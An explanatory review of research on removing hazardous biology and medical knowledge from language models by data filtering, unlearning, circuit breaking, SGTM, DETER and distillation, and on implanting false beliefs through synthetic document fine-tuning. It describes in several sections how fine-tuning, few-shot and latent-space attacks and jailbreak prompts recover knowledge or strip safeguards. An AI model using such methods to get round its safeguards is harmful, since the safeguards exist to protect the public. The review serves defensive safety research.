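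A latent-space attack needs access to the model's weights but doesn't change them. The attacker adds a calculated disturbance to the model's activations while it processes the prompt. The team optimised the disturbance at five layers on 32 held-out questions. On multiple choice, the attack was surprisingly effective against filtered models, and it was the only tampering attack to which they were not the most resistant. On the cloze test it failed against them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance improved the models' general technique for answering multiple-choice questions. That fits the cloze result, because recovered facts would have raised the cloze score too. Circuit breaking with LAT also had an advantage, since LAT trains a model against this kind of disturbance.

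### Fine-tuning with and without biology papers

The benign attack fine-tuned each model on general Wikipedia articles from WikiText, with the same settings as the adversarial attack. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without LAT. The filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change.

This is the study's clearest evidence about what the weights contain. General Wikipedia text, unlike biology papers, is very unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken models hundreds of specialised answers, so they must have kept the knowledge. A customer who fine-tunes a circuit-broken model for some ordinary purpose can therefore remove the safeguard by accident, and an attacker can remove it without any dangerous text.

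In the adversarial attack, the team fine-tuned each model on the forget set, going through the 24,453 papers twice, which took 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only small LoRA adapters. The WMDP-Bio questions come from these papers, so the attack trained each model on the source material for the test.

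All the models improved. The circuit-broken ones returned to the unprotected level after a little training, while the filtered ones were still noticeably behind the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to tampering as existing post-training safeguards.

That conclusion depends on what counts as resistance. In their shorter account, O'Brien and colleagues count filtering as tamper-resistant if the filtered model's WMDP-Bio score remains below the baseline after the attack. But the unfiltered model also learns from the papers during the same fine-tuning, so a filtered model could stay behind it throughout and still end up knowing more than the unfiltered model did before the attack. Compared with the unfiltered model before the attack, filtering holds the knowledge back for less time, and this comparison may matter more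 to a developer deciding whether to release the weights.

The attack was also weaker than it could have been. The team used one learning rate for all the models instead of searching for the best one for each. They also report the average of the four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. Like any attack that falls short, this one gives only a lower bound on what someone could recover. The team acknowledge this and have released their models so others can look for stronger attacks.

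Running 10,000 steps isn't much work either. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect that a shortage of good training text will hold attackers back more than the price of computing does.

A further experiment gives some support to that view. The team attacked the unfiltered and weakly filtered models with the 80,000 documents from the annealing data that the classifier had rated most likely to contain proxy knowledge, instead of the forget-set papers. After 150 million tokens of each kind of text, the papers had raised scores more than these documents had, especially on the cloze test. Text that merely resembles what the filter removed is thus less useful to an attacker than papers chosen by experts. The team expect the gap would narrow if the attacker had everything the filter removed, including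 the documents it rated lower.

### Answers placed in the prompt

A filtered model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the forget set. An expert should be able to answer the question from memory, while anyone else should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The model sees only the question in the closed-book version of the test, and also sees the abstract in the open-book version.

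Filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test, which also suggests that its questions contain few of the shortcuts found in WMDP-Bio. On the open-book test, they scored slightly below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models perform best when they combine information in the prompt with knowledge in their weights, and the filtered models have less of that knowledge.

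The test makes the attacker's job about as easy as possible. Each prompt contains the right passage and nothing irrelevant or contradictory, so the model only has to find the answer. A person planning something dangerous would have to find the right papers and connect many of them. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would help with that.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models, with or without LAT, made them fail to answer most questions even when the prompt included the abstract. One would expect this from a safeguard that reacts to the model's processing of a subject, whether the fact comes from the prompt or from training.

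The team then combined the open-book test with fine-tuning, and every safeguard failed, probably because fine-tuning removed the circuit breaker, as it had in the earlier attacks, and the abstract supplied the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both. If users can reach the model only through an interface, the developer can prevent fine-tuning and so keep the circuit breaker in place.

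O'Brien and colleagues also see a benefit in the filtered models' ability to use information supplied to them. A provider that keeps its weights private could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then let only approved researchers connect the model to a database containing that knowledge.

Filtering and circuit breaking together did better than either alone across the range of attacks. With circuit breaking added, filtered models resisted few-shot prompts and latent-space attacks, against which filtering alone had been weaker. Scores on the other tests, including those of general ability, stayed about the same. Adding circuit breaking helped only slightly, if at all, against adversarial fine-tuning, as one would expect if fine-tuning quickly removes the circuit breaker and leaves only the protection from filtering.

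### False documents on top of the filter

O'Brien and colleagues predicted that false information would strengthen a filter. To test this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set in two ways. For the "weakly" corrupted version, Claude replaced figures, technical terms and the names of organisms and chemicals with plausible wrong ones, which were meant to look normal to anyone but an expert. For the "strongly" corrupted version, it kept the subject of each paragraph but added so many misplaced references to school-level cell biology that the text made little sense.

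For Pellock blue, a weak rewrite of a workshop manual might give the firing temperature as 980 °C and misname the minerals. A strong rewrite would keep the glaze's name but surround it with muddled remarks about atoms and acids.

The team mixed each version into the annealing data of a strongly filtered model and repeated the attacks. On multiple choice, the false documents made the models slightly slower to learn proxy knowledge during adversarial fine-tuning. They didn't help against any other attack and sometimes made the models easier to attack. They also often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores. These results surprised the team, partly because Anthropic had earlier reported some success with false documents.

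O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit shortcuts. That could explain higher scores on multiple choice, but it would be a weaker explanation for a rise on the cloze test.

They also suspect that the rewrites failed to teach any consistent falsehood. Claude rewrote each passage separately, without a shared list of false facts, so one document might put the firing temperature at 980 °C and another at 1,210 °C. Training on both exposes a model to a lot of text about glazes without consistently reinforcing either temperature.

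A third possibility is that the rewrites put back some true basic material. The strong filter had removed many documents on these subjects, including basic ones, and Claude's instructions for the weak version were to leave anything below college level unchanged. Knowing the basic material could help a model rule out wrong answers.

More important for choosing between methods, the team did not try the false documents on an unfiltered model. Both models trained on false documents had already been trained on data that passed the strong filter, and the team compared them with models that had filtering alone. The experiment therefore shows whether false documents add anything to filtering, but not whether they would overwrite facts a model has already learned, which a developer with a finished, unfiltered model would want to know.

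The design also left little room for the false documents to help. The strongly filtered model already scored at chance on the cloze test, so they could not meaningfully lower that score. Any benefit had to appear in the multiple-choice score or in resistance to attacks. The failure is evidence against adding low-effort, uncoordinated rewriting to a filtered model. A developer who wrote documents around one agreed set of false facts might get a different result.

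### Training a chat model to help badly

The team also tried false content on two chat models, each with 1.7 billion weights. Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained one on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The aim here was to stop the models from helping with many kinds of harmful requests, and the team tested this with the same few-shot, prefix, latent-space and fine-tuning attacks.

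For the false-content safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on harmful replies that Claude had rewritten to give subtly wrong information while still complying with the request. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded answers to 250 harmful requests on whether the tested model complied and whether its answer would work. In the table, a higher score means a more successful attack.

| Safeguard | Unfiltered: no attack | Unfiltered: few-shot | Unfiltered: full fine-tuning | Filtered: no attack | Filtered: few-shot | Filtered: full fine-tuning |
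|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Circuit breaking with LAT | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Compliant but wrong replies | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Training on wrong replies made both models worse when nobody attacked them. The filtered model's score rose from 0.00 to 0.27 because it had learned to comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. The method clearly helped only against the few-shot attack on the unfiltered model, where the score fell from 0.67 to 0.29. After full fine-tuning, it made no difference to the unfiltered model and made the filtered one slightly worse.

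The scores may overstate the danger, because Claude's errors were meant to be hard to notice and GPT-4o may have given credit for instructions that would fail in practice. Even so, a developer would take a considerable risk by training a model to comply with harmful requests and relying on every answer to be wrong.

One of these models was trained on unfiltered data, so it may have held some of the true information that the wrong replies contradicted. The experiment still doesn't fill the gap left by the biology study, because the grades mix willingness to answer with correctness and don't show whether the model had lost any particular fact.

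### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Filtering did much less for the chat models than it had for biology. With no attack, the filtered chat model looked safer than the unfiltered one, scoring 0.00 against 0.16 (lower is safer). Under the few-shot attack it did worse, at 0.85 against 0.67. Full fine-tuning brought the two to almost the same level. Filtering also seems to have weakened another safeguard, circuit breaking with LAT. With that safeguard, the unfiltered model scored 0.09 under the few-shot attack and the filtered model scored 0.70.

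Maini and colleagues, and a second team working on toxic text, had already found that filtering harmful material could make a model more vulnerable to some prompt attacks. They suggested that a model may need to see bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. If that were true of all filtered material, filtering biology text should have made models more vulnerable too. Lee and colleagues (2025) had found, in models of up to 500 million weights, that filtering could make a capability hard to restore.

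O'Brien and colleagues reconcile these findings by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, or general tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. Scientific facts are precise and appear in only a small part of the training data, so if a filter removes that part, the model can't easily rebuild them from the rest. Propensities don't depend on particular facts. For example, a model that has never seen an insult still has the vocabulary to produce one, and a few examples in the prompt are enough to show it how. The few-shot results fit this account well, since the filtered chat model behaved safely until the prompt included examples of how to comply.

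The evidence for the distinction is still thin. The biology models and the chat models differ in size, training data, filters, attacks and scoring, any of which could have contributed to the difference in results. Answering many harmful requests also takes both knowledge and compliance, so a grade for the whole answer can't separate the two. A cleaner test would train two otherwise identical families of models, one on data filtered to remove a body of facts and the other on data filtered to remove examples of a tendency, and then attack both in the same way.

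## Relearning by fine-tuning: filtering against unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking but not with RMU. Later studies include RMU but use smaller models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to keep biology out of models trained on Wikipedia. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did the same for medicine with models trained on educational web pages, and Glarou and Jaggi reused much of their set-up to test DETER. All three studies measure how much fine-tuning it takes to relearn the targeted knowledge, using an unfiltered model as the reference.

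### RMU alone and RMU on top of a filter

Shilov and colleagues trained their main model, which has 254 million weights, on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled the articles, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed only the biology articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The team applied RMU to a model trained on all the articles. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on an equal mix of biology and other articles, with about 260,000 biology tokens per step. SGTM, in the last row, is the team's own method.

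| Protection | Steps to reach the reference model | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model needed about a seventh as much text as the strictly filtered one to relearn the hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger's tests suggest this is because RMU leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, so the attacker only has to make it usable again. However, the RMU training lasted only 250 steps of four examples each, and a longer or better-tuned run might have made the knowledge harder to recover.

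Rathi and Radford found a smaller gap. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens against document filtering as against RMU. Before the attack, the RMU model performed far worse on medical text, with about three times the loss of a model trained with their best filter, but its loss dropped steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps. Filtering's advantage over RMU also increased with model size.

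Glarou and Jaggi's results can't show that unlearning beats filtering, because they applied RMU to their document-filtered model, not to one that had learned medicine from the full data. At 1.03 billion weights, the filtered model matched the reference model on PubMed articles after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, and the filtered model with RMU matched it after 0.15 million. RMU therefore added very little resistance, since the difference of 0.05 million tokens is only slightly more than one step of the attack.

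### Text that a filter misses

A filter can fail in two ways. Its classifier may miss a whole document about the subject, or a document about something else may mention the subject briefly, like a home-renovation page that gives the firing temperature of Pellock blue in one sentence.

Brief mentions of medical topics are common, and Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing whole documents therefore misses some medical text and discards a good deal of harmless text.

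Token-level filtering keeps the documents and acts on individual tokens. Loss masking, the milder version, leaves a medical token in the model's input but does not train the model to predict it. Removal, the stronger version, also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model never receives it. On the renovation page, removal would let the model learn from the sentences about tiling but would replace the firing temperature with a placeholder.

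Filtering individual tokens requires a label for each one. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's activations into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one theme. They used Claude models to describe the features and pick out those about medicine, and kept 600. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it strongly, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. This was meant to catch a whole phrase about inserting a catheter, for example, and not just the word "catheter". Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads text in both directions because only the context shows whether "virus" is a medical or computing term.

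The compute slowdown from filtering is how many times more compute the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. For both methods, it grew with model size, across models from 61 million weights upwards. Compared with RMU, an attacker needed 3 times as many tokens to relearn the knowledge after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal.

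Glarou and Jaggi later tested token removal themselves and found a smaller advantage over document filtering. At 1.03 billion weights, relearning took 0.23 million tokens after token removal, about 2.2 times as many as after document filtering. The earlier figures imply a ratio of nearly 9 at 1.8 billion weights (13 divided by 1.5).

Several differences between the studies could account for this. Glarou and Jaggi set their document filter to catch 99% of medical documents, which made it a stronger baseline. They estimate that a threshold like Rathi and Radford's, which balanced missed documents against wrongly removed ones, would have left in 15% of medical documents. The test text also differed, because Rathi and Radford removed tokens unrelated to medicine from their medical articles, so a model could not lower its loss by getting better at ordinary scientific prose. Their largest model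 was also bigger, and in both studies token removal did better in the largest models than in the smallest.

SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking) deals with whole documents that the classifier misses. It reserves a small part of the network for the target subject and deletes that part after training. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, it reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. A document's label determines how the model trains on it.

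| Label | While the model reads the text | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Target subject | The whole network is active | Only the reserved weights |
| Other subject | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the remaining weights |
| None, or uncertain | The whole network is active | All of them |

The training in the first row concentrates biology knowledge in the reserved weights. The training in the second row trains the rest of the network to work without those weights, so deleting them afterwards does little harm. SGTM is a variant of an earlier method, gradient routing, which Shilov and colleagues found much more wasteful of training compute.

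Biology articles that the classifier missed fall in the third row and could in principle change any weight. Shilov and colleagues argue that these articles still mostly change the reserved weights, because the labelled articles have already made those weights respond to biology. They tested this on a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Even with nothing masked, Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English did. Updates to the other weights were nearly the same size for both languages, so update size does not fully explain why those weights learn so little Spanish.

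The same experiment measured how much the missed text still affected the model after deletion. The team left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled when training a model with 64 million weights. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The missed text therefore had about the same effect as ordinary training on less than 1% of it, whereas a filter that missed the same stories would have left all of them in the training data. That percentage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

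In the Wikipedia test, the SGTM model took no longer to relearn biology than the strictly filtered model. Some of that time might have been due to general weakness, because the SGTM model was also slightly worse at unrelated subjects. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general ability. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. The team ran the attack only on the Wikipedia model, where the share of wrong labels is unknown, so the effect of mislabelling on relearning time remains unmeasured.

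### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi rank documents by medical content and remove the most medical 20% of the corpus. The model trains normally on the rest, but every 50 steps it also takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which make up 5% of the full corpus. These extra steps add about 2% to the compute. The table shows how many millions of PubMed tokens relearning takes.

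| Model size (weights) | Document filter | Document filter plus RMU | Token filter | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning after DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as after document filtering. The timing of the gradient ascent seems to matter more than its design. When Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the finished, filtered model with 521 million weights, using the same documents, relearning took only 6% more fine-tuning. When they applied it throughout pretraining, the fine-tuning needed rose 13.5-fold. They suggest that the ordinary training steps keep supporting useful predictions while the ascent steps work against medical ones.

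A model's loss on medical text before an attack is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it will need to relearn that knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained two versions of DETER with different optimiser records. Their PubMed losses began 0.47 and 10.99 above the reference model's, but they needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to relearn, at 1.66 and 1.62 times the filtered model's. A developer who reports only a large rise in loss has therefore not shown that the rise will survive fine-tuning.

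Relearning still takes little data and training in absolute terms. Papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set average roughly 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335. An attacker facing the DETER model would need a few hundred articles and about 50 fine-tuning steps, which is not much of an obstacle for someone who can already fine-tune a model of that size.

The upward trend with size may not continue either. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, used a gentler setting for the largest model, and tested only medicine. They did extend the attack on the largest model to 16 million tokens, after which the DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one.

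### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in another

A document-filtered model with 224 million weights caught up after 0.12 million tokens in the attack by Glarou and Jaggi. In the attack by Shilov and colleagues, one of similar size took 85 million, about 700 times as many. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after 305 million tokens.

Model size can't explain the 700-fold difference, since the two models are almost equally large. Size also had little effect within the DETER study, where relearning after document filtering took between 0.10 and 0.13 million tokens across model sizes. It may still have helped the 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance*, which are far outside the range of sizes in the DETER study.

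The attacks differed in efficiency. Shilov and colleagues used about six times as many target tokens per step and report no search for the best learning rate, whereas Glarou and Jaggi searched separately for each model. Counting steps instead of tokens removes the effect of batch size, but the comparison is still about 325 steps to 3.

Text left behind by the filter seems to matter less. The strict Wikipedia filter removed three whole neighbouring subjects but increased the training needed for relearning only from 85 to 92 million tokens. In the DETER study, token filtering, which also removes brief mentions, at most roughly doubled the training needed.

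The threshold that ends the attack is a more likely explanation. The largest filtered model in the DETER study began with a PubMed loss only 0.21 above the reference model's, so the attack had only a small gap to close. Both models had also trained on educational web pages, not journal articles, so the attack probably lowered the filtered model's loss partly by teaching it the style of journal prose, which the reference model was never taught. In the Wikipedia study, the models had already learned the style of the text used in the attack, so teaching style helped the attacker little. Fine-tuning a filtered model on physics papers and checking whether its PubMed loss also fell would test this explanation directly.

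The results on medical exam questions give it some support, because the attack failed to narrow the document-filtered model's gap on them. The table adds the other methods and shows how much higher each model's loss on the correct answers was than the reference model's. All the models have 521 million weights.

| Protection | Before the attack | When PubMed loss reached the reference level |
|---|---|---|
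| Document filter | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filter | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filter plus RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The attack removed nearly all the extra loss from RMU but left the loss from filtering. Filtering thus looks weak when models are tested on predicting medical articles, but much stronger when they are tested on answering medical questions. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models on questions, which probably partly explains its more favourable result.

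The DETER figure needs some caution because that model went through a much longer attack, and part of its remaining medical loss is probably general damage. Its loss on non-medical questions ended 0.71 above the reference model's, compared with 0.15 for the document-filtered model. Subtracting the non-medical figure leaves DETER only slightly ahead of document filtering at this model size, though still well ahead at the two smaller sizes.

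The subject's breadth may also matter. Medicine shares vocabulary and reasoning with the biology and chemistry that stayed in the training data, so a filtered model can work out much of a medical article. WMDP-Bio questions cover narrower facts, which are harder to infer. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied breadth alone.

### Unlearning methods meant to survive fine-tuning

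Some unlearning methods are designed to resist fine-tuning. TAR, for example, trains a model against simulated attackers who fine-tune it. Glarou and Jaggi report that Qi and colleagues (2025), using stronger fine-tuning settings, found that such safeguards could be much less durable than their developers had claimed. RepNoise, another of these methods, had already failed in Deeb and Roger's test once they searched for better attack settings.

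Glarou and Jaggi also tried several methods on finished models. When they matched the models for general loss, circuit breaking, gradient ascent and SimNPO (a gentler relative of gradient ascent) all resisted fine-tuning less than RMU. Changing the unlearning optimiser didn't help either RMU or gradient ascent.

Newer loss functions have not clearly changed this. PALU, an unlearning method from 2026, spreads probability more evenly across the model's most likely next tokens. When Glarou and Jaggi adapted its loss for pretraining a model with 113 million weights, it gave less resistance to relearning than plain gradient ascent did for the same damage to general performance. This is weak evidence about PALU itself, which is meant for models that have already been trained.

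The relearning results for SGTM and DETER come from the teams that proposed them, and Glarou and Jaggi list comparisons with SGTM and TAR as future work. TAR and RepNoise proved less robust than first reported when other researchers attacked them, so a developer should treat the first report of how much fine-tuning relearning takes as provisional until others have attacked the method.

Distillation avoids the problem by discarding the unlearned weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues apply unlearning to a model, then train a new model from random weights to reproduce the first model's next-token probabilities. According to Rathi and Radford, a model distilled this way can match one trained only on harmless data.

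This result suggests that the suppressed knowledge stays in the teacher's weights but barely appears in its outputs. The student learns only from those outputs, so it does not pick up most of the knowledge. An attacker can therefore restore the knowledge in the teacher by fine-tuning it, but would have to teach it to the student from scratch.

Distillation could also reduce the harm from text that a filter misses. If the training text contains the firing temperature of Pellock blue, an ordinary model learns to predict 1,140 °C, but the student learns to predict whatever the unlearned teacher predicts. The method depends on thorough unlearning, since any trace of the true figure in the teacher's probabilities could pass to the student. Training a whole new model also takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning.

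### What the model loses besides the target

Biology is the subject closest to medicine among those Glarou and Jaggi wanted the model to keep. The table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct exam answers compared with the unfiltered model, for models with 1.03 billion weights.

| Protection | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
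| Token filter | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filter plus RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

All four methods damaged biology much more than other subjects. Adding RMU to the filter more than doubled the damage to biology, and the token filter did about as much harm. DETER raised the medical loss to three times that of document filtering while adding only a third to the biology loss. But in the smallest models, DETER did the most harm to biology, with a rise of 1.01, so a developer can't assume it will be selective at every size.

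A wider filter also does more harm to neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues measure the damage as the share of training compute an unfiltered model could lose and still match the model being tested. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the loss was 7% for the weak filter, 38% for SGTM and 67% for the strict filter. On general subjects, SGTM lost about 5%, while both filters produced a gain because the freed compute was used to train on other articles. The strict filter caused heavy losses in those three neighbouring subjects but added only about 8% to the fine-tuning needed for relearning.

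Unlearning can also damage a model's knowledge of subjects unrelated to the target. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested two open-weight chat models, with about 7 and 8 billion weights, on 100 forget sets, each with 50 Wikipedia passages on one of ten topics. After unlearning each set, they measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on the remaining topics. Accuracy on questions about the three groups fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points.

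That version of gradient ascent had no retain term. The two gentler methods that Su and colleagues tried did less damage, but they raised perplexity on the passages the model was meant to forget by at most 65%, so it had not forgotten much. The study did not include RMU.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning. They trained a statistical model on features of the forget text and the text to be kept, such as how close the two are in meaning and how their lengths and vocabularies compare. For gradient ascent on Llama, the predictions explained about 80% of the variation in damage on topics left out of the statistical model's training. A developer could use a similar check to find forget sets likely to damage nearby knowledge and rewrite them before unlearning.

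Removing a subject from the training data might also make it harder to control how a model responds to it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model can easily distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. But token-filtered models were worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so it would be harder to train them to refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering those about neurology.

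## Overwriting true facts with false ones: how deep it goes and what it costs

Implanting false facts in a finished model raises the same problem as unlearning, because the true facts are already in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues' false documents added almost no protection beyond their filter, possibly because the errors in each rewritten paper were unrelated to those in the others. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) avoids this by deriving every document from a single account of the facts to be implanted.

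### Building the documents

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure Anthropic uses. For Pellock blue, it would go as follows.

1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. It says that the glaze turns blue at 980 °C, explains why, and mentions consequences such as the kilns that potters buy.
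2. Extract a list of key facts that the documents must support.
3. For each key fact, ask a language model what kinds of document might mention it, such as supplier pages, exam papers and forum posts.
4. Turn each kind into specific ideas, for example a complaint from a potter whose kiln overheated.
5. Have the language model draft several documents for each idea.
6. Have it criticise and rewrite each draft to agree with the universe context.
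7. Fine-tune the target model on the results as if they were ordinary pretraining text, usually in one pass through about 40,000 documents.

Slocum and colleagues put the cost of writing 40,000 documents for one claim at about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. At about 500 tokens each, those documents total 20 million tokens. If each of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio needed its own set, the writing would cost about $100,000 and produce 25 billion tokens. One universe context could cover several questions, but these experiments implanted at most a few dozen facts in one model.

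Consistency with the universe context seems to matter most. Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step made a large difference, then found that, because of a bug, the model writing the drafts hadn't received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues tested this directly by improving poor documents one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the universe context, or state the claim more directly, helped much more than making them realistic. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions or invented ones.

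Variety had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect reasoning. The model usually began to take up a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more.

A model trained only on such documents tends to bring up the false claim when nobody has asked about it. Slocum and colleagues therefore added 40,000 ordinary web pages to the training data and began each synthetic document with a fixed marker, which the model saw but was not trained to predict. The model learned to raise the subject mainly after the marker. This greatly reduced the stray mentions but did not eliminate them.

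### The jailbreak test

Wang and colleagues tried SDF as a form of unlearning on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They taught it false information on four topics: making the poison ricin, making methamphetamine, making a petrol bomb, and breaking into a maximum-security biological laboratory. At first, the fine-tuned models still refused requests on these topics. The team then tested the fine-tuned models and the original with a jailbreak prompt containing 400 worked examples. The jailbroken fine-tuned models almost always gave the false information.

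The team also ran a 250-step automated search for jailbreak strings. It failed against the original model but succeeded against the fine-tuned ones, which gave the false information every time. The search therefore didn't recover the true information, but implantation may have made the refusals easier to bypass. The models' safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.90. Scores on general ability barely changed, and the models trained on false chemistry did no worse at college chemistry.

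The comparison covers one model and four topics and includes no other unlearning method. It also counts any false answer as a success, even an obviously false one. In one example, the recipe for a petrol bomb calls for orange juice and baking soda. An attacker would see that this is wrong and look elsewhere. A false answer wastes an attacker's time only if the attacker believes it, and the experiment did not test whether attackers would. Wang and colleagues themselves ask whether malicious users could compare answers or get the truth in some other way.

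The team also did not test a relearning attack. They fine-tuned some SDF models on unrelated mathematics, but not on the true facts or on other facts from the same subject. The result therefore shows resistance to two kinds of prompt, but not how much training it would take to restore the true facts.

### Showing the model both versions

The implanted claims did worst in a test that gives the model both the true and false descriptions and asks it to reason about which is more likely. Wang and colleagues call this their most stringent measure, and scores on it fell steadily as the false claims became less plausible. For example, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but identified it as false when given descriptions of both laws.

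The two tasks probably differ in what the model has to do. To answer an open question, it has to retrieve one version of the fact, and training on 40,000 documents has made the false version much easier to retrieve. When the prompt includes both versions, the model only has to judge which fits better with everything else it knows. The training taught it a false law of gravity but left in place plenty of knowledge about orbits and tides that fits only the true law.

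Someone who already suspects the right answer may therefore get more from the model than someone who has no idea. The team also put the true description alone in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The models then mostly chose the true answer in multiple-choice questions that offered both versions, but their scores on open questions and on the side-by-side comparison fell much less.

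### How far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared SDF with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, which rewrites a specific association directly in the weights.

The model used false claims in its reasoning when they were introduced through SDF or prompting, but AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce this effect. For example, after training on the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, the model applied it when writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

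Only SDF held up when the team challenged the models' false beliefs. It told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in text containing the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. Models that knew the claim only from a prompt often gave it up, whereas SDF models usually defended it, sometimes with supporting details from the synthetic documents. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a cubic law of gravity.

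Training a model to trust its prompt does not seem to make it hold false claims as firmly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a variant that keeps the claim in a marked part of the prompt and trains the model to accept whatever appears there. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave up the claim when a user pushed back over several turns.

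Longer reasoning made little difference to SDF models. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, question its own knowledge for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position during this reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This may reflect the model's habits more than the strength of the implant, since its training probably gave it little reason to doubt what it had learned. The team acknowledge that later models might learn to question their knowledge in this way.

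The team also looked for signs of the truth in the models' activations by training a probe, a simple classifier, to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. It usually labelled the implanted claims true and the real facts false.

A stricter probe gave a less favourable result. The team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they left unaltered. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. It identified most of the false implants, missing only some about recent events. This doesn't prove that the model represented the identified claims as false, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

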